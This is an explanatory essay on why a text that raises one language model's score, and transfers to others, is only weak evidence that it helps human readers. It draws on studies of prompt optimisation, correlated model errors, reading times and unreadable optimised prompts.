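# Why transfer between language models is weak evidence that a text helps people

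## What it means for a text to help a model or a person

A language model is a computer program that continues a text by predicting which words are likely to come next. These programs can now answer exam questions, so researchers can use them as inexpensive test readers. A researcher gives a model an explanation, a set of notes or a list of instructions, has it do a task, and scores the text by how much better the model does with it than without it. If the same text also helps several other models, that is weak evidence that it will help people.

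Suppose a teacher has written a two-page study note for first-year students on confidence intervals, the ranges that statisticians report around an estimate. A developer wants to improve the note but has no students to test it on, so she has a program rewrite it several hundred times. After each rewrite, a language model, model A, answers 50 exam questions with the note in its prompt, and she keeps the rewrite only if A's score goes up. By the end, A gets far more questions right. She then gives the finished note to three other models, B, C and D, and their scores rise too.

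The figures below are invented, as is the developer. They show correct answers out of 50.

| Reader | No note | Teacher's note | Rewritten note | Gain over no note | Gain over teacher's note |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 24 | 28 | 39 | +15 | +11 |
| Model B | 26 | 29 | 35 | +9 | +6 |
| Model C | 21 | 25 | 28 | +7 | +3 |
| Model D | 30 | 33 | 36 | +6 | +3 |
| Students (average) | 27 | 33 | unknown | unknown | unknown |

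A *reader model* is a language model whose success at a task after reading a text is used as the text's score. Model A is the *source reader*, the one the program optimised the note for. B, C and D are *second readers*, which get the same note although the program didn't optimise it for them. A *gain* is a reader's success with the text minus its success with a stated comparison, and *transfer* is a gain on a second reader. *Human benefit* is a gain measured on people who do the task. The developer hasn't measured human benefit, but she has full rows for the four models and wants to infer the missing cells in the fifth row, for people.

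The comparison has to be stated because the answer can depend on it. If the students would score 33 with the rewritten note, that would be 6 more than with no note but the same as with the teacher's original note.

### How a text comes to fit a model

Before a model processes text, a *tokenizer* cuts it into tokens, which are mostly words and fragments of words, and replaces each token with a number. In *pretraining*, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust its weights, the internal numbers that determine its output, so that it predicts the next token better. *Post-training* then turns this predictor into an assistant that follows instructions. *Fine-tuning* means continuing to train an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples, either as part of post-training or later for a special purpose. Post-training also brings in human taste. *On the application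 of Large Language Models for language teaching and assessment* (2023) describes how this worked for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. People judged which of two generated texts was better, and the developers trained a scoring function to rank the preferred text higher.

All of these change the weights. *Optimising a text against a score* leaves them alone and changes what the model reads. Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess*, put the difference compactly. Write f(x; θ, p) for the answer that a model with weights θ gives to question x after reading the prompt p, the instructions placed before the question. Training searches for a better θ. Prompt optimisation holds θ fixed and looks for

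p* = arg min over p of Σ ℓ(f(x; θ, p), y),

where y is the correct answer and ℓ counts the errors. The winning text p* is therefore the best one found for one particular θ. The formula contains no other reader, human or machine.

The search is usually a loop of trial and revision. In the method that *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) proposes, the model tries a few tasks, then a language model receives the transcripts, scores and any error messages and proposes new instructions. If these do better on the same tasks, they join a pool of candidates and the method tests them on a larger set. One prompt for a search task grew from a single line to a long page with headings, worked examples and practical advice. It looks much like something written for a new employee, which is part of why people find such texts convincing.

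The closest real counterpart to the study note is in *SkillOpt* (Yang, Gong and colleagues, 2026), which optimises one instruction document of roughly 300 to 2,000 tokens. A separate model proposes additions, deletions and replacements, and an edit is kept only if it strictly improves the reader model's score on a held-out set of tasks. The final score comes from a third set that is not used for editing. The developer with her 50 questions needs the same precaution, because a program that rewrites a note against fixed questions may write the answers into it. On a spreadsheet benchmark, the optimised document raised GPT-5.5's score from 41.8% to 80.7%. A spreadsheet document optimised for GPT-5.4 also improved the scores of every smaller GPT model tested, though these models all came from the same company as GPT-5.4.

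### Rating, assisted success and learning

"The note helps students" can mean that they find it clear and would recommend it (a *rating*), that they answer more questions correctly with the note in front of them (*assisted success*), or that they still do better a week later without the note (*learning*). People often confuse these meanings, including in studies.

The model scores in the table measure assisted success, because the models had the note in view and their weights did not change. To measure a model's counterpart of learning, one has to train it on the material and then test it without the material. *Evaluating Explanations* (2020) does this. Its "student" models receive explanations during training but not at test time, and the benefit of the explanations is how much better the students then reproduce a teacher model's answers. Few text-optimisation loops work this way, so even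 if their results carried over perfectly to people, they would mostly show that a text helps people while they have it in front of them.

One large trial measured both ratings and success. In *LLM-based Text Simplification and its Effect on User Comprehension and Cognitive Load*, Guidroz, Ardila and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini models spend 824 rounds refining a prompt for simplifying difficult texts. The score was itself a rating. One model graded readability from 1 to 10, another counted lost, added or distorted information, and the loop maximised the difference between the grade and the count. The team then gave original or simplified texts to 4,563 people and asked them comprehension questions.

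When readers could see the text, accuracy was 44.3% with the original and 48.2% with the simplified version. Accuracy was up to about 9 points lower among people who could no longer see the text, but the simplified version kept its advantage of around 4 points. These people answered the questions immediately after reading, so the result reflects short-term retention and gives little evidence of what they would remember a week later. Readers of the simplified version also felt more confident and found the text easier, and these gains were more uniform across subjects than the gains in accuracy. Guidroz and colleagues conclude that confidence is a poor proxy for comprehension.

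In this case, a prompt tuned on scores from models produced texts that did help people. That counts in favour of the practice, but it is not a clean test of the inference from models to people. The scores already reflected human judgements, because the team had tuned the readability grader on people's judgements of 129 pairs of texts.

*Evaluating and Optimizing Educational Content with Large Language Model Judgments* (He-Yueya, Goodman and Brunskill, 2024) comes closer still to the study note, but it relies on ratings from a model and from teachers, and did not test any pupils. GPT-4 wrote algebra worksheets. GPT-3.5 read a description of an eighth-grader and predicted how likely that student would be to solve each of six test problems after using the worksheets, and GPT-4 tried to raise that prediction. Teachers compared ten of the worksheets in pairs, and their preferences correlated with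 the predicted scores (r = 0.661).

The paper's two example worksheets show that a worksheet can get a high predicted score despite basic errors. One has a predicted score of 34 and the other 87. The higher-scoring worksheet contains three problems, about giraffes and zebras, theatre seats, and flowers, and none has a whole-number answer. A pupil who follows the printed hints correctly arrives at 6.75 zebras. In the lower-scoring worksheet, only one of the four problems has this fault. Pupils might still have learned more from the higher-scoring worksheet, because it gives the equations and the other mostly does not. But the predicted score is not enough to establish that, and He-Yueya and colleagues write that model judgements should not replace evaluation with students.

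Researchers who study people infer learning from assisted success just as often. *The Wrong Test* (2026), a blog post on how AI has made learning harder to measure, discusses a review by Deng and colleagues of studies in which students used ChatGPT. Of the 51 studies behind the review's estimate of the effect on performance, nine let students use ChatGPT during the assessment, nine clearly forbade it, and 33 did not report which. If students could use ChatGPT during the assessment, a higher score may reflect the chatbot's work rather than their own. Students cannot be relied on to notice the difference. PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning* describes a school experiment in which pupils who practised with an unrestricted chatbot copied its answers, including flawed ones, and were then unprepared to solve similar problems alone. Their sense of how much they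 had learned did not match their results.

### What transfer rules out

The rewritten note raised A's score and also those of B, C and D, for which nobody optimised it. From this the developer concludes that whatever makes the note work lies in the note and has nothing to do with A in particular, so it will work for students.

Researchers regularly make this argument up to its third sentence. In *CoEvoSkills*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent write its own packages of instructions and scripts, then gave them to six other models from five companies. Those models improved by about 35 to 44 percentage points over their results without the packages. The researchers conclude that the packages "encode reusable task structure rather than model-specific artifacts". *Reward-Free Evolving Agents via Pairwise Validator* (2026) draws nearly the same conclusion from prompts that carried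 over from one small model to others.

Neither work claims that the texts would help a person. Zhang and colleagues noticed that instructions written by human experts help models unevenly, and make them perform worse in some fields. They hypothesize that workflows that feel natural to an expert don't suit the way a model works. If they are right, there is little reason to expect that texts that help models will also help people.

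Transfer between models is informative because it often fails. When Lesort and colleagues moved optimised chess prompts between models, performance improved in 31 of 49 pairings, got worse in 16 and stayed the same in two. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) reports that accuracy fell by an average of 1.4% when prompts tuned for one of eleven models were used with another. In *Distilling Reasoning Traces into Advisory Prompts for Software Engineering Tasks* (2026), models gained an average of 3.5 points from advice distilled from their own work and 1.3 points from advice distilled from another model's.

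The benefit of some texts depends on which model reads them. Among the chess prompts, the one with the largest gain on its own model lowered the scores of five of the seven others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) describes a milder case, in which prompts cut to the minimum for one model had lost material that other models still needed. One of these prompts worked on none of the five other models. Transfer does establish that a text's benefit is not due entirely to a peculiarity of one model, since the text also raises the scores of others.

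Two explanations remain. The note may carry *content any reader can use*. Perhaps one of the rewrites added a worked example of what "95% confidence" does and does not mean, which would help students as it helped the models. Or the note may rely on a *shared quirk*, a property that language models have in common and people lack. For instance, all four models may have seen the same phrases next to the same kinds of answer in pretraining. The quirk could also be as ordinary as an ability to read dense shorthand. If the rewriting packed the rules into shorthand that models handle easily but a first-year student cannot follow, the note may not help students at all, even if its statistics are correct.

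Philosophers of science call the practice of confirming a result by several different means robustness analysis. Schupbach's *Robustness Analysis as Explanatory Reasoning* argues that a further test adds support when it can distinguish the favoured explanation from a rival that earlier tests did not rule out. Testing a text on model B can rule out the explanation that it works only on model A, but not the explanation that it works because of a quirk both models share.

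A small calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how much this costs. Before trying the second readers, the developer gives 50% to usable content, 30% to a peculiarity of A and 20% to a shared quirk. Gains on all three second readers would have a probability of 0.8 under usable content, 0.8 under a shared quirk and 0.05 under a peculiarity of A. She sees the gains, multiplies and rescales:

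- usable content: 0.50 × 0.8 = 0.400, now about 70%
- shared quirk: 0.20 × 0.8 = 0.160, now about 28%
- peculiarity of A: 0.30 × 0.05 = 0.015, now about 3%

The transfer is some evidence of usable content, since it raised her confidence in that explanation by 20 points, but it raised the probability of a shared quirk by the same proportion. Testing ten more models of the same sort could eliminate the remaining probability that the gain comes from a peculiarity of A. Her confidence in usable content would then reach 0.50 / 0.70, or about 71%, and further models of that sort would not raise it. It could go higher if shared quirks transfer less reliably than content does, and the two explanations can each account for part of a gain. The limit depends on how likely a shared quirk was to begin with, and so on how much the models have in common.

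A reader without the quirk can separate the two, and for the study note that reader is a student. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (2026), a review of AI tutoring systems, likewise recommends that developers who test tutors on simulated students evaluate them across several models and validate them independently with people.

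## What language models share, and what their agreement is then worth

The more likely the models are to share a quirk, the less the gains on models B, C and D should count as evidence that the text helps people. Even models from four rival companies can come to share a quirk in several ways.

### Where shared quirks come from

Pretraining is the most obvious source of similarity between language models. The developers of the major models all draw on the public internet, so their models have processed many of the same encyclopedia articles, textbooks and revision sites, in quantities no person could read. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) compares an English-speaking child, who has experienced at most 100 million words by the age of 12, with Meta's Llama 3, which was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Models also retain more of what they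 process than people do. Some memorise a passage after a handful of exposures, and researchers have got models to reproduce long passages word for word.

A text can therefore help a model by bringing up something the text does not contain. Oh and Linzen give the example of a sentence that begins "Elvis Presley was born in the city of", which models are much more likely than people to complete with "Tupelo". In the study note, the phrase "repeated sampling" could work the same way. Many textbooks use it beside the correct definition of a confidence interval, so a model is more likely to give that definition when the phrase is in its prompt, whether or not the note explains it. All four models would gain from the phrase, while a first-year student who had never seen it would get nothing from it.

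Models also split text in similar ways. *From Tokens to Thoughts* (2025) reports that most families of tokenizer overlap in vocabulary, often by more than 60%, though an early tokenizer from the model BERT shared under 16% with any other group. Some of the overlap comes from borrowing. *Reducing Tokenization Premiums for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) reports that the vocabularies of Llama 3 and OLMo 2, another open model, are both based on that of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Some overlap would arise even without borrowing. In *How Much is Enough?* (2025), two of three tokenizer algorithms needed only 150 to 180 gigabytes of text to produce over 90% of the vocabulary that they produced from 900 gigabytes.

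A model receives each token as a single unit, without direct access to its letters. An odd abbreviation or a scrap of computer code that is one token could carry strong associations for every model with that token in its vocabulary, while a student would take it for a typing error. Most tokens in a note in ordinary English are words, so this is probably the least important of the shared causes. The comparisons of vocabularies don't test whether a text's benefit ever depends on the vocabulary.

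Post-training makes models more alike in how they respond to a text. Companies train their assistants on similar kinds of human preference, and the assistants learn to react strongly to features such as numbered steps or a command to name the assumptions before answering. Suppose the rewritten note opens with "State which quantity is random before you answer". A model may follow that instruction on all 50 questions. Students might also benefit from doing so, but many would skim it once and forget it.

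*Distillation* means training one model on the output of another. If model B was trained on A's answers, it may have picked up A's peculiarities, and a gain on B would then count as transfer even though the developer had more or less tested A twice. She can't always find out whether two models are related in this way. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that a model from Google and one from the company Writer picked the same wrong option on 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated link between the two. Different tokenizers don't rule out distillation, since *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) presents a method for distilling between models whose vocabularies only partly match.

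Finally, models share abilities that people lack. A model does not tire between the first question and the fiftieth, and it has every word of the prompt available throughout. Nearly all current language models are *transformers*, which compute a representation of each word from a weighted average over the words before it, and nothing in that calculation makes earlier words less available. In experiments Oh and Linzen describe, models gave the second occurrence of a repeated passage a probability close to one, while people predicted it less accurately and sped up less than verbatim memory would allow. People also struggle with sentences such as "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", while models have little difficulty with them.

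A search that rewards only A's score does not penalise sentences that rely on exact recall. It can produce a text that defines a term on page one and uses it at the bottom of page two, or that lists forty exceptions in a row. Any second model used as a check will cope with this too, because practically every language model the developer could choose has exact recall. Exact recall therefore differs from a shared quirk such as a memorised phrase, which one model may have missed.

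### How alike the models' answers are

Researchers mostly measure how similar models are by comparing their mistakes, since two good models will agree on many questions simply by being right. Kim and colleagues used two public collections of answers to multiple-choice questions, one covering 349 models (from the company Hugging Face) and one covering 71 (HELM, from Stanford). They counted how often two models that both got a question wrong had chosen the same wrong option. On HELM, where each question has three wrong options, random choice would produce agreement in a third of these cases, but the models agreed in 60%. On the Hugging Face questions, most of which have nine wrong options, the models agreed in 42% of cases, compared with about 13% expected by chance.

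They then looked at which pairs agreed most. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2 percentage points to a pair's agreement. Accuracy mattered far more. By their regression, two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 14 points more often than two average ones. On the Hugging Face questions, a shared company added 7 points and a shared base architecture 8, while the same difference in accuracy added about 5. On both datasets, a developer who picks the best model from each of three rival companies will get models more alike than she might expect.

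Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a finer measure. For each question they multiply the probabilities that two models give to an option and add up the products over all the options, which gives the chance that the models would agree if each drew its answer at random from its own probabilities. They average this over the questions and compare it with what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach:

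κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

A κ of 0 means that two models agree no more than independent ones would. Among 130 models, κ rose with accuracy, even though the comparisons paired only models from different developers to keep distillation from inflating the result. Harder questions accounted for little of the rise. The trend was stronger in post-trained models, as expected if post-training is one of the causes.

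Both of these results may include mistakes that people make too. Examiners write wrong options to tempt students, and students who answer wrongly will also tend to pick the tempting one. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that some wrong answers may be closer to correct than others. Without students' answers to the same questions, nobody can tell how much of the 60% comes from mistakes that only models share.

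*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) comes closer, because it counts a label as correct when it matches what most people chose. A hundred people had labelled each of 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. Nine models from seven families then labelled the same pairs. All nine disagreed with the human majority on 51 pairs, whereas fewer than one such pair would be expected if their errors were independent. In about half of these 51 cases, the models labelled the pair a contradiction when most people did not.

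Forecasting gives the highest figures. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, Spiro (2026) had GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro estimate the probability of 568 events from Metaculus, a forecasting website. The error is the estimate minus the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Between pairs of models, these errors had correlations of 0.74 to 0.82, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall in exact proportion.

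The models made their estimates in 2025 and some of the events dated from 2019, so their training text may have contained the outcomes. Spiro flagged the 27.1% of questions on which all three models were very confident and right. Removing those questions barely changed the average correlation, from 0.77 to 0.78, but this check misses outcomes that appeared in the training text of only one or two models.

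The measurement method also inflates the figure. Forecasters' errors on a question all include the same outcome, so two forecasters who knew nothing and always answered about 50% would have almost perfectly correlated errors. Spiro contrasts the result with correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters, but that range comes from other researchers' earlier work and may not be comparable. He suggests overlapping training data, similar post-training and similar architecture as causes, but tests none of them.

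### Reading times

Word-by-word reading times show another difference between models and people. People slow down at words they did not expect, so researchers can use a model's word probabilities to predict how long people will spend on each word. They usually calculate the word's *surprisal*, −log P(word | the words before it), and check how much it improves a prediction that already uses simpler facts such as the word's length and frequency.

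In early work, the better a model was at predicting the next word, the better its surprisal fitted people's reading times. From around 2022, the relation reversed. Oh and Linzen conclude that current models predict words much better than human readers do, so their surprisal is too low. Aoyama and Wilcox (2025), in *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, observed the same pattern within the training of small models, where the fit to reading times rose early, then levelled off or fell while the models kept improving at prediction. *Surprisal from Larger Transformer-based Language Models Predicts fMRI Data More Poorly* (2025) extends the finding to brain imaging, and *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best* (2026) reports the best fit from models that behave like simple counts of short word sequences.

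*A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) recounts that larger models predict rare words too accurately, which explains part of the divergence between models and human readers. A student stops at "heteroscedasticity" and a strong model doesn't, so the model's performance is a poor guide to whether the student will have trouble.

Researchers disagree about the rest of the explanation. Oh and Linzen point to memory, but in *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025), giving models a human-like fading memory made them worse at predicting reading times. The intermediate layers of large models may also be closer to human expectations than the final output is. *The Depth of a Prediction* (2026) cites work in which predictions from the intermediate layers of 30 models fitted reading times better than those from the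 last layer, although that work chose the best layer for each dataset after seeing the results. All of this is only indirect evidence about whether a text helps people, because reading time measures effort, and a text that takes effort can still teach.

### The case for expecting texts to carry over

People wrote most of the text that models learn from, and they wrote it for other people. Textbooks contain worked examples, definitions and warnings about common mistakes because these help readers. A model that has learned to predict textbooks has learned what usually follows such passages, so a note that contains similar passages may well help both models and students. Guidroz and colleagues' trial of simplified texts fits this view, though human judgements had shaped its scores.

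In Kohli's data, when all nine models gave a pair of sentences the same label, that label matched the human majority 90.9% of the time. When at least one model disagreed, the models' majority vote matched the human majority only 63.1% of the time. Agreement between models is therefore some evidence about people, but far weaker evidence than agreement between nine independent votes. If the votes had been independent, a unanimous panel would have been wrong about 0.02% of the time instead of 9.1%.

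Even the errors that models make may come largely from people. Spiro compared how far models and people overestimated the chance of events in each of five subject areas. For questions that closed before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, the correlation between the two was 0.87. In technology, for example, both overestimated by about 25 percentage points. He infers that the models inherited the biases from what people had written. However, the 0.87 correlation rests on only five data points and fell just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. For questions that closed after the release, the correlation was −0.28.

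These points concern ordinary texts and questions, but the study note came from a search for texts that raise A's score. If a worked example raised the score by two questions and dense shorthand raised it by four, the program would have kept the shorthand. Models and people can respond alike to most texts and still respond differently to the ones such a search finds, because the search uses only models' responses. The chance that models share a quirk therefore depends on how the text was produced as well as on how similar the models are.

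### What a run of successes is worth

That chance is the main quantity in a simple calculation. Call it *c*: the probability that a text which is useless to people helps models through a quirk they all share. If there is no such quirk, let *q* be the probability that the text still raises the score of any one second reader, for instance by luck or because that reader resembles A. Assume that these successes are independent of one another. For *k* second readers,

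P(all *k* gain | no human benefit) = *c* + (1 − *c*)*q*^*k*.

The term with *q* shrinks quickly as the developer adds readers, and *c* stays where it is.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that *c* is 0.6 and *q* is 0.3, that a note which helps students has a 0.95 chance of helping all the second readers, and that the developer starts out 50% confident that her note helps students. If the note does not help students, one second reader still has a 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.72 chance of gaining from it. After one second reader gains, her confidence therefore rises to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.72), or 57%. It is 61% after three gain and still 61% after ten. The table repeats this for other values of *c*, and its last column shows her confidence if she tries a single second reader and it does not gain.

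| Chance of a shared quirk, *c* | One gain | Three gains | Ten gains | One failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 57% | 61% | 61% | 15% |
| 0.4 | 62% | 70% | 70% | 11% |
| 0.1 | 72% | 88% | 90% | 7% |
| 0 | 76% | 97% | over 99.9% | 7% |

In the earlier calculation, she gave 30% to a peculiarity of A and 20% to a shared quirk. This corresponds to *c* = 0.4, and the limit was nearly the same.

The limit comes from the *likelihood ratio*, which is how much more probable the results are if the note helps students than if it doesn't. Multiplying the odds before the test by this ratio gives the odds after it. The top of the ratio can't exceed 1 and the bottom can't fall below *c*, so the ratio can't exceed 1/*c*, which is about 1.7 here. A colleague who began at 20% would end up at 28%, however many models agreed. Lowering *q* would get the developer to the limit sooner but wouldn't raise it.

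The ceiling rests on the assumption that every reader she adds has the same quirk. A reader that might lack it would lower *c*.

Even 61% is generous, because it assumes that a useful note has a 0.95 chance of helping all the second readers, however many there are. If each reader instead has an independent one-in-twenty chance of not benefiting from a useful note, the probability that all ten benefit is 0.95^10, or 0.60. That is no higher than the probability for a useless note, so after ten successes out of ten the developer should be only 50% confident that the note is useful, less than after one success. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) analyses this effect in archaeological finds, legal evidence and cryptographic tests, and concludes that even a surprisingly low rate of systemic failure makes high confidence very difficult to achieve.

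A failure is stronger evidence than a success. If the note doesn't help people, a second reader fails to gain from it with probability (1 − *c*)(1 − *q*) = 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28. If the note does help people, that probability is 0.05, so one failure lowers the developer's estimate of the chance that it helps them from 50% to 15%. The failure also rules out a quirk that all the models share, so the most likely remaining explanation is that the note suits A alone.

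This asymmetry depends almost entirely on the 5%. If useful notes failed on a given model 20% of the time, one failure would lower her estimate only to 42%, and at 28% it wouldn't change her estimate at all. The 5% may be too low. Zhang and colleagues found that instructions written by human experts made models perform worse in some fields. A model may also have already learned the material, in which case a note that would teach a student a great deal won't help it. So a failure should weigh heavily only if the model had room to improve and the note contained something it hadn't learned.

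### How many readers ten models amount to

If the readers are neither identical nor independent, a formula from survey statistics gives a rough count. Averaging *k* independent measurements divides the variance of their errors by *k*. When the errors are correlated, part of that variance stays, and the readers are worth

*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

independent ones, where *r* is the average correlation between two readers' errors. At *r* = 0.6, ten readers count as 10 / 6.4, or about 1.6, and no number of them would count as more than 1/*r*, or about 1.7.

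Kohli applied the formula to his nine models. *SynthAVE* (2026), which describes a system for labelling products in online shops, applies it to 21 combinations of model and prompt.

| Readers | Average correlation *r* | Effective number | Limit, 1/*r* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli: nine models | 0.39 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| *SynthAVE*: 21 combinations | 0.36 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Spiro: three models | 0.77 | 1.2 | 1.3 |

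Spiro gives 1.3 for his three models, which is the limit this formula gives for an unlimited number of models. People's errors are correlated too, but less so. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same sentences count as four to six independent labellers.

It is unclear whether choosing models from different families helps. In *SynthAVE*, the correlation was 0.53 within a family and 0.34 across families. In Kohli's panel, the difference was only about 0.05, and each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different companies. The most similar pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

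Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, offer a more practical way to choose models. They tested panels of five and seven models, replacing up to two members with models that made different mistakes. The replacements were individually less accurate than the models they replaced, but each panel became slightly more accurate and its errors more varied. A developer looking for second readers might likewise do better with a weaker model that makes different mistakes than with another leading model.

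The effective number also depends on what is measured. For the same 32 models, Li and colleagues get about two if they look only at whether each answer is right. They get between 2.3 and 3.8 if they measure how well the panel reproduces the spread of people's answers, and between 4.2 and 6.5 if they measure how varied the models' errors are.

These figures all concern answers to questions, but the developer needs one for texts. For texts, the error would be the difference between a model's gain and the students' gain from the same note, and *r* would describe how closely the models' errors rise and fall together from note to note. If every model gained six more correct answers than the students did from every note, this constant difference would not affect *r*, and averaging over more models would not remove it. To find it, the developer would have to give at least some of the notes to students.

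## Unreadable prompts that work on many models

The values of *c* in these calculations are invented, but some real texts help several models and mean little or nothing to people. Researchers first found such texts by searching for very short prompts, and more recently by asking a model to write without regard for human readers.

### Prompts found by reward

Deng, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *RLPROMPT*, looked for the best prompt of a fixed length, such as two or five tokens, for a given model and task. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 2.5 billion two-token prompts, which is too many to try, so they trained a small network to propose prompts one token at a time. The language model does the task with the finished prompt, the network gets a reward based on the result, and training makes the tokens that earned a high reward more likely. When the task is to sort texts into categories,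 the reward depends on the gap between the probability the model gives to the correct category and the highest probability it gives to a wrong one. The reward doesn't measure the prompt's grammar or meaning.

The winning prompts are often gibberish. One, for turning negative customer reviews into positive ones, is "Parameters Comparison )=( Compare either". Another, "imentariesariesaryary", gets the model RoBERTa-large to sort news stories into four topics with 80% accuracy. Some make more sense, and prompts for judging reviews often contain emphatic words such as "absolutely" and "downright". Across seven sorting tasks, RoBERTa-large averaged 75.8% accuracy with five-token prompts from the search and 68.6% with prompts written by people.

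Deng and colleagues then tested whether two-token prompts found using one model worked on others. The models classified film reviews as positive or negative, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. GPT-2 continues a text, whereas RoBERTa fills in blanks, and the two come from different companies. The table shows some of the results, as the percentage of reviews classified correctly.

| Model the prompt came from | RoBERTa-base | RoBERTa-large | GPT-2-medium | GPT-2-large |
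|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-base | 88.2 | 89.9 | 83.2 | 87.8 |
| RoBERTa-large | 84.6 | 90.7 | 80.9 | 78.8 |
| GPT-2-medium | 79.9 | 90.5 | 82.1 | 85.5 |
| GPT-2-large | 81.0 | 87.8 | 82.5 | 88.1 |

RoBERTa-large scored almost as high with prompts from GPT-2-medium as with its own, and 7.7 points higher than with a human-written prompt that put "It was" before the blank. Prompts from large models worked less well on small ones. For example, the smallest GPT-2 scored 65.5% with prompts from GPT-2-large and 72.2% with its own.

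Human-written prompts did better on a second task, in which GPT-2 models of five sizes rewrote customer reviews to reverse their sentiment. The score, out of 100, combined sentiment, fluency and how much of the content survived. Prompts found on each size beat random tokens on all the others. They also beat the human-written prompts on the two smallest models, but the human-written prompts generally did better on the two largest, GPT-2-large and GPT-2-xl. Even on GPT-2-xl, which is tiny by current standards, a good plain instruction could match the gibberish. One human-written prompt, which includes the words "Here is a rewrite of the text, which is more positive", scored 62.3 on that model, while the prompts that the search had found on it averaged 61.4.

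### Evil twins

Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2024), in *Prompts have evil twins*, wanted a prompt with the same effect as an ordinary one, rather than a higher score. They gave an ordinary prompt *p*\* to a model and collected 100 of its responses, d₁ to d₁₀₀. They then searched for a prompt *p* that would make the same responses about as likely, which means making this quantity small:

D = (1/100) Σ [log P(dᵢ | *p*\*) − log P(dᵢ | *p*)].

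D estimates the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ, which is 0 when they are identical. The search swaps one token at a time, using the model's gradients to pick swaps that are likely to reduce D.

For "Describe the star formation process", the search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a D of 4.4. When GPT-4 was shown the same 100 responses and asked what prompt could have produced them, it suggested "What leads to the creation of new stars?" This prompt is far easier to read, but its D was 16.3. Some twins are partly readable. The one for "Name two ways to aerate soil" still contains "aerate soil", "ways" and the Hungarian word for "two", so a patient person might guess what it means.

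The researchers tested 100 twins found on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, on 13 other open and commercial models. GPT-4 rated each response from 1 to 3 by how well it answered the original, ordinary prompt. Vicuna-7B got the top rating on 71 of the 100 twins, Gemini Pro on 75, GPT-4 (rating its own responses) on 62, and Claude 3 Haiku on 36. The remaining models each got it on 53 to 71.

Neither work includes direct evidence of how the prompts affect people. Deng and colleagues had people rate the rewritten reviews, but not use the prompts, and Melamed and colleagues call the twins unintelligible because of how they look. That judgment is hardly in doubt for "imentariesariesaryary", but it would be worth testing for the twin about soil.

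### What the models respond to

To test whether a twin works only through a few meaningful words, Melamed and colleagues replaced each token with a marker for an unknown word. The replacements generally changed the model's behaviour more in the twins than in the ordinary prompts, so the strange tokens contributed to the twins' effect.

In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), three of the same researchers, searched for twins on 17 open models and on a small model they had trained on children's stories, with whole words as tokens. They deleted each token in turn. One token usually mattered far more than the others, and it was most often a punctuation mark, though nouns made up the largest share of the tokens overall. For example, the twin of "Tom was nice and they played together in the grass." begins "Bee Squeak Dickie paw" and ends "dancers."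 Deleting its full stop had about six times the effect of deleting "Bee".

Ordinary prompts depend on nouns and punctuation in the same way, so this dependence alone can't explain the twins. The twins differ more clearly in that their tokens are rarer in the training text, at least for the two models whose text the researchers could examine. The researchers suggest that models may have had too little training on such tokens, and that this would give the search a stronger signal to follow. This makes it more plausible that an odd token in a study note could affect the note's score through something other than the token's meaning.

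They also compared a model's internal states after a twin and after the ordinary prompt. A transformer computes its output in successive layers, and each layer's state can be converted into a provisional prediction of the next token. In instruction-tuned models from several families, the predictions for the two prompts were similar in the early layers, diverged in the middle and converged sharply in the last few. A simple classifier could tell twins from ordinary prompts using a small number of internal values. The models therefore reach a similar output without simply converting the twin back into the ordinary prompt.

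This similarity between families is consistent with a shared quirk but doesn't establish one. Each model processed twins found for it, so the comparison cannot show why a twin from one model works on another. The researchers leave that question to future work. They also tested no model with more than 3 billion parameters.

### Text that one model shortens for others

More recent evidence comes from *prompt compression*, which shortens a text to save computing costs. LLMLingua, a method from 2023, uses a small language model to estimate how much each token matters and drops the least important ones. Its successor, LLMLingua-2, instead trains a classifier on data from a stronger model to decide which tokens to keep, as *Prompt Compression in Diffusion Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. *CompactPrompt* (2025) describes a method that replaces repeated phrases with placeholders. Some models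 handled the result better than others, and the paper warns that too many placeholders make a text harder for models as well. A person can probably still read a lightly compressed text, much as they would a telegram, because these methods keep much of the original wording.

Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Do Not Always Need Readable Language*, dropped the requirement that people be able to read the text. They told a model to rewrite a document using the most compact words from any language, along with symbols, emojis and logical operators, and called the result BabelTele. They did not search for wording that raised a score, and they did not give the writing model the questions that others would later answer from the text. Several language models assign BabelTele a far lower probability than the original English, yet models can use it.

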